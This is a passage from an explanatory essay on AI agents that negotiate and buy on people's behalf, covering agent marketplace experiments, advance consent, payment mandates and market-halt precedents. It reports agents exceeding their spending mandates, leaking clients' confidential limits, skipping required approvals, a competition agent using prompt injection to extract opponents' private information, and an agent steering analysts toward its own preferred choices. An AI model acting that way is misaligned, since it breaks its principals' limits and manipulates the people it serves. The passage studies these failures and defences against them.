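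People may also have had good reasons not to mind. The markets differed in what people bought as well as in what they paid, and someone might sensibly prefer the market where he overpaid by $3 for a lamp he loves. The median item cost $12, so many of the losses were too small to matter. The participants were volunteers from one AI company who traded spare belongings with colleagues, using $100 that the company had given them. One asked his agent to be nice because he didn't want his co-workers to think of him as a haggler. People who buy from strangers with their own money might look more closely at the price.

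On the other hand, these employees could compare results from four markets, which an ordinary customer can't do. If Ana spends around $80 a week and her agent overpays by 2%, as the weaker buyers did in the simulated negotiations, she loses about $83 a year. At the Project Deal rate of about 12%, she would lose about $500. A single week's receipt wouldn't look wrong at either rate. The higher figure is probably too high for milk and paper cups, because competition between sellers limits what they can charge a weak haggler. A second-hand bike, by contrast, has only one seller.

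### How much the instructions matter

Better instructions may not make up for Ana's weaker model. In Project Deal, people who told their agents to be aggressive did not get significantly better results. As buyers, they paid 56 cents more than others, a difference that could easily be chance. As sellers, they received about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Giving an agent a specific price may therefore help more than telling it how to behave, though the higher asking prices could also reflect better items.

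The agents did follow instructions about style. One man asked his agent to act as "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and it stayed in character throughout, even describing itself wiping away tears over a folding bike.

Project Swap tested instructions more directly. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* reports that Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher, a sixth of the gain from using Opus instead of Haiku.

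A much larger experiment, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), found that instructions matter. In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries competed by writing instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from what people had written. Each agent faced every other in three negotiations, over the price of a chair, a flat's rental terms and a job offer. That made about 120,000 negotiations, and recent press accounts give a later total of more than 180,000.

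The researchers used another model to score how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Warm agents, which were told to be friendly and sympathetic, reached more deals. They got less for themselves in the deals they reached, while dominant agents got more. But when the two sides could benefit by trading concessions on several issues, as in the rental and job negotiations, warm agents still earned more overall because fewer of their talks failed.

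This may partly explain why aggression achieved so little in Project Deal, since losing some deals can cancel out the gains from better terms in others. The experiments also differed in that Anthropic's employees mentioned a style during a short interview, while Vaccaro's competitors wrote a whole strategy, tested it against other agents and revised it based on the results. The winner combined standard advice on preparing for a negotiation with techniques specific to AI. So Ana probably wouldn't gain much by adding "drive a hard bargain" to her mandate, but she might gain from a tested strategy.

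A 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform. Anthropic acknowledges that its own result is in some tension with this finding. If the study is right, people who are good at writing instructions will have an advantage even when everyone uses the same model.

### Limits that agents break or give away

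Some agents overspend despite clear instructions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues told each buyer's agent to reject any price above its budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, broke this rule in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while none of the other seven models exceeded 5%. Agents broke it only when the budget was below the list price. Overspending agents would therefore be most dangerous for people with little money.

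Generous budgets caused other problems. Some experiments gave the buyer a budget 20% above the list price. When sellers' agents asked how much the buyer could spend, many buyers' agents told them, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The sellers' agents then named a price close to the budget, and some buyers' agents accepted it even though it was above the list price. The most recent models in the study avoided this mistake. But averaged over all the models, agents with the largest budgets got discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller than agents with the smallest budgets, because they tended to accept any offer within their limit.

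If Ana tells her agent that she will pay up to $100, she may therefore get a worse price than if she had said $85. But a lower cap can make her miss good deals, so she might do better to give her agent both a $75 target and the $100 limit, though the study didn't test this. The researchers deliberately did little to refine the agents' instructions, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

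The other side may also trick an agent into revealing the limit. According to Clubic, one of the most effective agents in Vaccaro's competition used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages that got its opponents to reveal private information. This makes it riskier to give an agent more information, which is otherwise the obvious way to prevent misunderstanding.

### Telling the agent more

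An agent that gets only 61% of someone's preferences between pairs of books right could ask more questions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the person will use the answers. At $30 an hour, an hour-long interview would cost Ana too much for a single book, but only about 60 cents an order over a year of weekly deliveries. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to weigh the quality of decisions against the effort they save, so many will presumably stop after five minutes anyway.

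More questions won't help if nobody thinks of the right one. A list of what the man owned would have brought up the snowboard, while another hour of conversation might not have. Ana's agent could similarly learn things from her past orders and delivery complaints that she wouldn't think to mention. But a seller's agent would then have more to extract, so Ana's agent should keep what it knows about her tastes separate from what it may disclose.

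An agent that interviews people about what they want can also influence their answers. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional data analysts worked with Claude on advice for a fictional farming cooperative. They made four choices, each between two defensible methods, and a secret coin toss determined which method the agent argued for. The analysts chose that method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without the agent's influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned that the arguments came from the agent.

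Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and choosing a statistical method is different from choosing coffee. Even so, if professionals can mistake an agent's arbitrary preference for their own, Ana might do the same during a long interview. A maker that earns commission from certain sellers would have a reason to let its agent encourage this. It would be safer for the agent to ask what she wants before it suggests anything.

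### Asking when unsure

A short question at the right moment may be more useful than a long interview beforehand. Suppose Ana's agent can save her $6 by choosing noon delivery, but she may need the milk before seven. If she does, noon delivery costs her $15, for a net loss of $9. If the agent estimates a 20% chance that she needs it early, asking her prevents an expected loss of $1.80. The question takes a minute of her time, worth 50 cents, so the agent should ask. At a 2% chance, asking prevents an expected loss of only 18 cents and isn't worth her time. The break-even point is a little under 6%.

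The calculation works only if the agent estimates its own uncertainty realistically. The agent that bought the duplicate snowboard might not have asked even if the experiment had allowed questions, because all its information suggested that the man would like the board. Several agents in the Visa shopping trials were free to ask obvious questions and didn't. A good agent would also check a few things it rated as near certain, especially before an expensive purchase.

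An agent should consult its user before the talks start or once it has a finished deal, so that its questions don't slow its counteroffers. Clubic, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about when an agent should go back to its user during a negotiation. Lawyers also have to decide when to go back to their clients, though they can usually ask for a day to think.

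### Comparing agents

A person who can't see how well her agent haggles could find out by giving another agent the same job. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* reports that the advertising group Dentsu did something like this around Black Friday 2026, giving Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dot the same shopping tasks and price caps. Between them, the agents placed 22 orders. Muse waited for Black Friday and spent $14.32 more than it would have by buying midweek. In eight of the ten tasks that left the choice of brand open, it considered only one brand. Someone who used Muse alone would have seen a purchase within her budget on the biggest sale day of the year. Dentsu gave Dot a B+ and Muse a B−, but the shops had posted prices, so the test didn't measure how well either agent haggles.

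Ana couldn't easily run such a test herself. Suppose a rival agent would save her $2.50 an order on average, but the saving varies from week to week with a standard deviation of $10. To have an 80% chance of detecting the saving, she would need to compare about 125 orders, or nearly two and a half years of weekly shopping. A consumer organisation with access to thousands of customers' orders could run the test in a day.

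The Project Swap report raises the possibility of official certification for agents, according to Realtid. It points out that American stockbrokers must seek the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams, and it suggests that agents may need something similar, along with a test of whether each one has understood its client. The test matters because comparing prices can't detect misunderstanding. Two agents could both find Ana an excellent price for noon delivery without either having understood what she wanted.

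Ranking ten books, as the Project Swap participants did, would be too short a test of how well an agent represents one person. An agent that ranked the books at random would match a person's order on at least 28 of the 45 pairs (62%) nearly one time in five, so a score of 62% is weak evidence of how well any single agent represents her. A useful test would need more comparisons, preferably between things she buys.

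### Agents for people who can't pay

The strongest agents cost money. Clubic reports that OpenAI offers its personal agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra, only to Pro and Business Premium subscribers, and that Meta charges people who use Muse heavily. Vaccaro told the Financial Times that agents could help people who never had the time or money for a professional negotiator, but warned that they could widen gaps in bargaining power if the best ones go first to the better-off. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also warn that markets run by agents could increase inequality, and consider auctions as a way to divide resources fairly.

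The simulated negotiations roughly indicate how much Krier's publicly funded basic agents would help. Against a DeepSeek-R1 seller, a buyer using GPT-3.5 got 3% off the list price, while a buyer using DeepSeek-R1 got 6%. A basic agent would therefore get someone who would otherwise have paid full price about half the discount a strong agent would. That is worth having, unless merchants respond by raising their list prices. The basic agent would also need regular upgrades, because its users would fall further behind each time the paid agents improved.

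A public body could also publish instructions that negotiators have tested, which would cost much less than running the models. Vaccaro's competition suggests that good instructions can improve a cheap model's results, though the two kinds of instructions tried in Project Swap produced only slightly different results. The public body would have to decide how hard the agents should push. Clubic reports that the cooperative agents in Project Swap were twice as likely as the ruthless ones to accept a book they ranked lower. A government might well prefer its free agents to be cooperative. If so, the people who relied on them would tend to give way to people who had paid for ruthless ones.

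## Consent given in advance

Most of the deals Ana's agent makes will bind her before she sees them, no matter who supplies the agent or how well it negotiates. If she agreed to last night's $74 order at all, she did so the previous evening, when she wrote the mandate. People have long consented in advance through standing orders, powers of attorney and maximum bids left with auction houses. But Ana's agent picks the seller, the price and the terms, whereas a standing order only repeats a payment its owner chose.

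### Why a mandate might be enough

The argument for advance consent is that people may bind themselves through representatives. Ana's mandate limits what her agent may accept as her representative, and the agent stayed within those limits. On this argument, she has consented to the deal, even if she has never heard of the seller.

The argument that people can consent in advance is strong. If Ana lets a friend bid up to $100 for her at an auction, and the friend wins at $80, she can't refuse to pay on the grounds that nobody asked her about $80. She had already agreed to any price up to $100. Making her approve each bid would also override her sensible decision about how to spend her time.

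The argument holds, though, only if the agent really represents Ana. If it secretly favours sellers who pay its maker a commission, it isn't the agent she thought she was appointing, and her signature on a mandate doesn't change that. She must also have asked for nothing beyond the stated limits. Suppose her mandate covers beans, milk and paper cups, delivered before seven, for no more than $85. Several kinds of deal would meet those terms, and she could still fairly complain that she never agreed to them.

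### Deals that fit the mandate

Suppose the seller offers $74 and adds a clause that repeats the order every week for a year. Ana set no rule about renewals because she never thought of them. If her agent may accept anything she didn't forbid, she has consented to spending $3,848. But if it may accept only what she mentioned, it can't even agree to the seller's ordinary rule about returning milk crates. Neither reading matches what people mean when they send someone shopping.

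In 1960 the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn proposed a middle course for printed forms that nobody reads. The signer specifically agrees to the few terms the parties bargained over, and gives blanket assent to the rest as long as they are not unreasonable. On this view, Ana's mandate covers the crates but not the year of renewals. Somebody still has to decide which terms are unreasonable, and ordinary practice is a poor guide if it changes fast. Sellers' agents could learn within days which clauses buyers' agents accept, and every seller would soon use them.

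Many deals that are each harmless can also do harm together. Imagine that advertising sellers take five cents off their price if Ana's agent tells them how many coffees she sold in one particular hour. One hour's figure is worthless by itself. But the agent makes 300 of these deals, covering a month of opening hours and saving her $15. A data broker buys the figures and sells them to her landlord, whose agent can now see how much rent she could afford and asks for another $200 a month. Ana would have agreed to each deal if somebody had described it to her, but that doesn't mean she consented to the whole set, which she would have refused. A cap on total spending wouldn't have helped. She needed a limit on how much information her agent disclosed in total, and she would have had to think of that beforehand.

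Another seller offers $5 off if Ana's agent raises her limit to $95 for later orders. Tonight's price is within the mandate, but by accepting, the agent would be rewriting the document that gives it its authority. An employee who may spend $85 can't authorise himself to spend $95 by signing a form. The same thing can happen less visibly. If the agent signs a year's exclusive contract, the $85 limit stays the same, but Ana can't buy from the other 39 sellers that year. Every contract restricts later choices a little, so a ban on all such deals would leave the agent unable to buy anything. A more workable rule would make the agent ask before it commits her for longer than, say, a month.

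Ana might also have written only "get me the best price". The lowest price per kilo is $6, but that is for a 200-kilo pallet of beans, which costs $1,200 and would go stale long before she could use it. Her usual eight kilos cost $9 a kilo, or $72. People often give human buyers instructions this vague, and it works because the buyer knows what a café is and can ask. An agent may know that too, and nobody needs to specify everything. But the vaguer the instruction, the more the agent's maker, rather than Ana, decides what it means.

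In the last case, a seller offers $8 off for delivery at four in the morning, in a van with a loud refrigeration unit. The mandate allows this because four is before seven. The van wakes the tenant upstairs, who has no agent in the talks, and Ana can't consent for him even with a better mandate. A deal that affects outsiders isn't always wrong. The 39 sellers who lost the order are also worse off, and nobody thinks they had to approve. The test is whether the deal takes something the outsider has a right to, and the law settles that before any bargaining starts.

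The argument therefore works well for the price Ana pays and the goods she named, but much less well for side terms and accumulated effects. It doesn't apply to the tenant at all.

### When the other side can enforce the deal

Courts already face problems like these, but they mostly decide whether a seller can hold Ana to a deal. The seller can sometimes do so even if Ana did not fully consent, because the law also protects people who relied on her agent.

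In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the law, describes how an agent gets the power to bind a principal. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act as it does, based on what she has said or done. This rule works fairly well for an instruction like "get me the best price", since no sensible agent would believe that Ana wanted 200 kilos. Apparent authority depends on what the other party believes. If a seller reasonably believes that the agent may make the deal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did, the deal binds her even if she had privately forbidden it.

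Suppose Ana tells sellers that an agent buys for her and privately caps its spending at $85, but the agent agrees to pay $95. A seller who couldn't see the cap can probably hold her to $95, while one who had seen it can't. Showing sellers the cap therefore protects Ana from unauthorised deals, but hiding it keeps them from pushing the price up to $85. The agent also can't raise its own limit for a seller by claiming more authority, because that authority must come from the principal.

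These rules are about human agents. The Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so a malfunction in Ana's software has the same legal consequences for her as a malfunction in any other tool. A court might apply the rules on authority by analogy, or it might treat the software's $95 offer as Ana's own.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, makes clear that programs can make contracts for people. Two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The Act also lets a person undo certain errors, such as ordering 100 bags instead of 10, if the other side's program gave her no chance to correct the mistake and she acts promptly. But this applies only to errors she makes herself while dealing with someone else's program, not to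 errors her own program makes.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law went further in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024). By default, the Model Law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them. But the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it. If Ana's agent accepts $740 for the usual order, the seller should realise that something has gone wrong. The year of renewals is harder, because a seller could plausibly say that such clauses are normal. The rules have legal force only where a legislature has enacted them.

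### Whose knowledge counts

Unexpected prices have already led to a lawsuit between two companies whose programs traded without anyone watching. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide what a program's owner knew about such a trade.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017 a technical oversight at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices, and its list of offers nearly emptied. B2C2's program lacked the data to calculate a price, so it used its default of about 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. The exchange then automatically closed out the positions of customers who had traded on borrowed money, which meant buying ether from B2C2 at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

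Quoine argued that the customers' side had made a mistake. In English and Singaporean law, a court can undo a contract if one side was fundamentally mistaken about its terms and the other side knew. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority considered the programmer's state of mind, because programs of this kind do only what somebody has written. It asked whether he had chosen the default price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it, and meaning to profit from that. The majority found that he had not, and that any mistake concerned how the exchange would work, not the terms of the trades. B2C2 won its contract claim. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the prices, and he had no doubt that such a trader would have seen an obvious error.

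The majority's approach fits Ana's agent badly, because no programmer chose its offers. Suppose a seller's agent misplaces a decimal point and offers the order at $7.40. Ana is asleep, and the engineers who built her agent have never heard of the seller. If only the engineers' knowledge counts, nobody on her side knew of the mistake, and she could keep the bargain because she wasn't watching. Yet her agent may have logged that $7.40 looked like an error. Under Lord Mance's test, a court wouldn't have to decide whether that note counts as anybody's knowledge. The test would also protect Ana if her own agent made the absurd offer. Courts elsewhere need not follow either view, and the judges were dealing with programs that follow fixed rules.

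### Agents that exceed their instructions

The argument for advance consent also depends on the agent keeping to its mandate, and some agents overspent in the simulated negotiations of Zhu, Sun and colleagues. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested more thoroughly whether agents do so, using SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a benchmark that checks them against duties drawn from agency law.

In one scenario, Ethan has a hospital bill of $5,450. His agent may settle for $2,650 or less without asking him, must ask him about anything between $2,650 and $3,600, and must never agree to more. It must also ask before sharing his pay slips, and must not mention that he has just inherited money. The hospital is played by a script that concedes by a fixed formula, so every agent faces the same opponent. If the agent reveals Ethan's limit, the hospital offers exactly that amount and stops conceding.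 Liu built 252 such situations and ran each with seven opponent tactics, such as false urgency or instructions hidden in messages. In 30% of the situations, the person the agent represents tightens the limit partway through.

Liu counts an episode as a success if the agent reaches a deal within its mandate, or walks away when no such deal exists, without exceeding its authority or revealing anything confidential. The 17 models succeeded in between 6% and 75% of episodes. A simple program with fixed rules succeeded in 92%, though Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach.

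Most agents stayed within the absolute limit but were bad at keeping it secret. Depending on the model, 1% to 26% of episodes ended in a deal worse than the principal's limit, and agents revealed the limit in 2% to 80%. One agent told an internet provider that its client wanted a $165 credit but would complain to the regulator unless she got at least $145, and she got $145. Agents also skipped a required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes. After a principal tightened a limit, 13% of the agreements satisfied only the old one.

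Liu's figures on overstepping are more reliable than those on disclosure, because a program can read them directly from the agreed price and the list of approvals. To find disclosures, the program searches messages for particular numbers and phrases, so it misses paraphrases, and nobody checked its results by hand. The scenarios are artificial, and the opponent exploits a disclosed limit more aggressively than today's agents tend to. Liu tested only freely downloadable models, with their reasoning switched off or set low, so the percentages don't show how the best commercial agents would behave. They do show that neither a mandate nor a completed deal is evidence that the agent followed its instructions.

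Liu also tested a remedy on a mid-ranked model, using ordinary code to check each binding step against the mandate and block those the principal hadn't authorised. Deals beyond the limit disappeared, and breaches of authority fell from 12% of episodes to 2%. But the overall success rate rose only from 30% to 33%, a difference that could be chance. The gain was small because the agent still revealed secrets as often as before, which is much harder to prevent with code than signing a bad deal.

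### A signed payment mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies that kind of check to payments. Its rules let shops, wallets and card companies confirm what a buyer authorised. Google contributed it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). The current version, 0.2, added support for purchases made while the buyer is absent. Its number marks it as a pre-release, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*.

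AP2's *Flow Examples* begin with a buyer who is present. Ana's agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a digital statement of its contents. The agent picks a card from her wallet and drafts two documents. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that Ana authorised the cart, and the payment mandate shows the wallet provider, the card network and the payment processor that she authorised the payment. Ana reads both on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* bars language models from running this screen. She approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.

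Each mandate includes a hash of the merchant's statement, a short code computed from the text, which changes if anyone alters the text, so a thief can't attach her payment to a different cart. The wallet provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the cart and starts the payment, and the processor checks that the payment belongs to that cart. Signed receipts then go back to the agent, which leaves a good record of an approval given for that one deal.

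If Ana wants to sleep, she signs "open" mandates instead, which contain conditions rather than a finished cart. They name her agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them. During the night, her agent fills a cart, writes "closed" mandates for that exact purchase, signs them with its own key, and presents them along with the open ones. The merchant checks the cart against Ana's conditions on goods and shops, and the payment companies check the amount against her conditions on money. A merchant that can't tell whether the cart meets a condition can return an error, which brings Ana back to approve the purchase herself.

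In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a buyer permits an agent to buy a pair of gold trainers in one size from one shop, for at most $200, within an hour. The agent buys them for $199. Ana's order is harder to express. AP2's ready-made conditions for a cart cover only the shops the agent may use and the items and quantities it may buy. Its payment conditions cover such things as the amount, dates, frequency and total budget. None covers delivery before seven. AP2 also gives the example of a buyer who wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage", which somebody would have to translate into a list of acceptable ticket codes. Developers can define new conditions, but a shop must treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed. If Ana adds one about delivery, a shop that doesn't recognise it will turn her order down or wait for her to wake up.

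AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from taking over an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Other parties enforce conditions that limit the damage. A hijacked agent still can't pay $95 against a signed limit of $85, and it can't raise the limit because it can't sign an open mandate for Ana. A total budget also limits how much it can spend through many small payments. But AP2 verifies only that Ana permitted a purchase, not that she would want it. The agent may still pay $84.99 for an order worth $74, accept a clause about renewals or give away her sales figures.

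Her signature may also prove less than it appears to. In one version of the scheme, Ana approves on a screen run by the agent's maker, which then signs with its own key, so the record shows only that the company vouched for her consent. A shop that processes its own payments would presumably also see her $85 limit when it checks the payment. The price is fixed by then, but the shop could use what it learned when she returns next week. The limit itself could also be misread. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but one of its own examples gives it as 100.50, which a strict program would reject and a lenient one might read as about a dollar.

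Signed mandates are supposed to help settle disputes, but AP2 leaves others to decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. Card companies also don't yet routinely share what a customer authorised an agent to do. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, October 2026) reported that EMVCo, the card networks' technical standards body, was developing a way for them to share this.

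### Taking the price away from the agents

AP2 checks a price after the agents have agreed on it. The technology company Cognizant has demonstrated a system in which the agents never set the price. The system is a vendor's demonstration and isn't in use as a service. Its author, Cognizant's chief AI officer Babak Hodjat, writes that transactions between agents aren't practical yet because people don't trust agents with money.

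Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a buyer who wants a Christmas trip for no more than $1,000. Her agents can ask travel companies about their offers, but the prices they hear aren't binding. To get a binding price, they must go to an arbiter, which is ordinary code that both sides use. The buyer's $1,000 limit is in a mandate that her agents can't write or change. Each travel company submits a sealed bid with the lowest price it would accept, also through code that its language model can't influence.

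One company lists the trip at $1,050 and would accept $910. The arbiter takes the buyer's ceiling or the list price, whichever is lower, which gives $1,000. Since that is above $910, a deal is possible, and the arbiter applies Nash's rule by choosing the price p that maximises

(1,000 − p) × (p − 910)

The answer is the midpoint, $955, which leaves each side $45 better off than its limit. If the buyer's ceiling had been $900, the arbiter would have reported that no agreement was possible. In the demonstration, it returns three offers from different companies. The buyer may approve one, and the system waits for her approval before reserving her money, confirming that the trip is available and issuing a receipt.

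A cheap agent and an expensive one would get the same price here if they started from the same limits, so Ana couldn't lose money through weak haggling. Flattery and false urgency wouldn't change the price either. But each side can still try to get a better price by misstating its limit. If the buyer enters $920 instead of her true $1,000, the price falls to $915 and she saves $40. If the company claims that it needs $980, the price rises to $990. If both do this, the limits no longer overlap and they lose a trip that was worth $90 to them together. Cognizant acknowledges that the rule doesn't reward honesty.

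It also acknowledges that the final price can reveal something about the private limits, but the price can reveal them almost exactly. The buyer knows her own ceiling and can see the list price. Given an offer of $955, she can double it, subtract her $1,000 ceiling and get the seller's $910 limit to within a cent or two. The seller can work out her ceiling in the same way. Because she sees the offer before she approves it, she could also decline, come back with a ceiling of $912 and pay $911. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), which describes a later demonstration with a hotel, adds a limit on repeated negotiations over identical bookings. That makes this harder, though asking for slightly different dates might get round it.

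The arbiter's formula includes only price, not timing, quality or cancellation terms, so it would have sold Ana milk at noon. In the demonstration, the buyer's approval makes up for this, because she can compare the three trips and reject a bad one. She couldn't do that at 1,200 deals a day, so the system would depend entirely on what she had put in the mandate.

### What valid advance consent would need

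Ana's mandate could meet most of these objections and still fit on one screen. Its scope would have to cover what the agent may promise as well as what it may buy. She could let it accept ordinary terms of sale but require it to ask her before agreeing to renewals, exclusive contracts or any commitment longer than a month. The agent should have no power to change the mandate, and it should turn down deals that infringe an outsider's rights, such as one involving a van that breaks the local rules on noise at night. This rule doesn't give the tenant a say, but it keeps Ana's agent from trading away his rights.

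Limits have to apply to totals as well as to single deals. Besides her limit of $85 an order, Ana might set a limit of $400 a month and forbid the agent to disclose her sales figures. Code outside the agent should enforce these limits wherever possible, since Liu's results suggest that telling a model about them isn't enough. Such enforcement barely exists yet for limits on what the agent may reveal.

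She also has to understand what she is signing. A clear summary helps, but she could read one and still misjudge what it permits. A better check would be to show her half a dozen deals the agent would accept under the mandate, including an expensive one and an odd one, and ask whether any surprise her. The milk at noon would come up here. If she can't predict roughly what her agent will do, her signature gives it legal power but doesn't express much of a choice. Higher stakes justify more effort, and a small purchase like paper cups needs no such check.

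Ana must be able to withdraw or tighten the mandate at any time, and the change has to reach everyone who relies on it. If she dismisses her agent but a seller reasonably believes it still acts for her, the rules on apparent authority may let the seller hold her to its deals. Mandates that expire quickly limit this risk, and AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task. It also recommends that agents give users a way to manage their active mandates, but leaves the design to each provider. Withdrawing a mandate stops only future deals, so Ana would need a separate right to cancel an order the agents have already agreed on.

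Finally, she needs a record she can use against her own agent's maker as well as a seller. It should contain the mandate as she saw it, any later changes, the final terms, and a short reason for each choice that involved more than price. If the maker signed on her behalf with its own key, she should also hold a copy that the maker can't alter.

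## Slowing, stopping and reversing deals between agents

If Ana wakes to find that her agent bought the wrong things overnight, she has to stop it, work out what it bought, and cancel what she can before the delivery vans leave. Securities markets faced this problem first, because by 2010 programs were trading shares and futures faster than anyone could follow. Exchanges and regulators have since tried several of the remedies that people now suggest for AI agents.

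### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the SEC, which oversees American share trading, and the CFTC, which oversees futures, investigated together. Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their report.

At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program that set the pace of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished in 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, partly by hand.

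High-speed trading firms bought many of the first contracts and soon tried to sell them again. Outside buyers were scarce, so the firms passed contracts among themselves, trading over 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the volume, and the fund's program sold faster in response, regardless of whether the volume came from many buyers or from other programs trading the same contracts back and forth. The E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

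At 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Duffy (2010), the head of the company that owns the exchange, told the Senate that the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. No person could have reacted in time. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

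Individual shares fared worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that paused automatically when prices moved too far. The pauses gave their staff time to check the data but left hardly anyone to trade with. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, placeholder prices that firms had posted only because the rules required them to quote something. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a few stocks, but orders went to other exchanges, according to a review by CME Group, the Chicago exchange's owner. Accenture traded at one cent more than two minutes after E-Mini trading had resumed. So a halt can give buyers time to arrive when it covers a whole market, but uncoordinated halts can drive them away.

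That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. A sale at half the 2:40 price was not cancelled. The cancellations covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

### Knight Capital

The broker Knight Capital caused a similar emergency for itself on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician copied new code to seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers but not the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code split customers' orders into smaller ones, and a later change to the software kept it from stopping when an order was complete. In 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5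 billion of unwanted shares, had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, and lost over $460 million.

Knight had several chances to prevent this. From 8:01 that morning, one of its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but the e-mails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw large holdings build up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, and no software enforced it. While the system kept trading, staff tried to repair it by removing the new code from the seven servers that worked, which caused the same fault on those servers.

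According to Daily Maverick, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled only trades made at prices 30% or more away from the opening price, which affected six stocks. Knight had traded 154 stocks. In a statement quoted in *SEC* (2012), a notice by the law firm CMS, the SEC's chair said that two measures adopted after the Flash Crash had limited the damage: new trading halts had stopped the wildest price movements, and clear rules about which trades to cancel had given the market certainty. The cancellation rules protected the people who had traded with Knight but left Knight with the loss. The firm later also paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013).

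### Where the comparison fails

The exchanges could cancel trades by formula because Accenture shares are identical and anyone could look up their 2:40 price. Ana's order has no such reference price. If her agent pays $95 for beans, milk and cups delivered before seven, that could be a mistake, poor haggling, or a fair price in a week when milk is scarce.

The SEC can also make every American stock exchange follow the same rule. Even so, the exchanges' halts didn't match in 2010, and CME Group (2010), which ran the market where the pause had worked, responded by urging regulators to require uniform price limits and pauses. No single body could halt or cancel every part of the deal if Ana's agent bought from a Dutch seller through a Californian platform and paid with a third company's wallet.

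Shares also pass through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides of each trade and takes over the obligation if one of them fails to pay or deliver. In 2010 the parties had three business days after a trade to deliver the shares and the money, so when the exchanges cancelled trades that evening, they were mostly correcting records. Ana's milk would already have been delivered. Officials also had time to meet because the stock market closes in the afternoon, but agents can trade all night.

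### What a fault can cost

Knight's loss depended on how fast it traded, how much it lost on each trade, and how long it took to stop. The same calculation gives a rough estimate for any agent:

loss = deals per minute × loss per deal × minutes to detect, understand and act

Suppose a fault makes Ana's agent close 20 deals a minute and lose $15 on each. She needs four minutes to notice, five to understand what is wrong and one to switch the agent off. In those ten minutes, she loses $3,000. Knight Capital made about 89,000 trades a minute for 45 minutes and lost an average of $115 on each. Popper (2012) reported the loss at the time as about $10 million a minute.

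The estimate assumes that every bad deal costs the same, which may be too optimistic. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading, and the price moved by over 10%. A large buyer with a faulty agent can push prices against itself in the same way, making its later deals worse than its first, but Ana's café is too small for this to matter.

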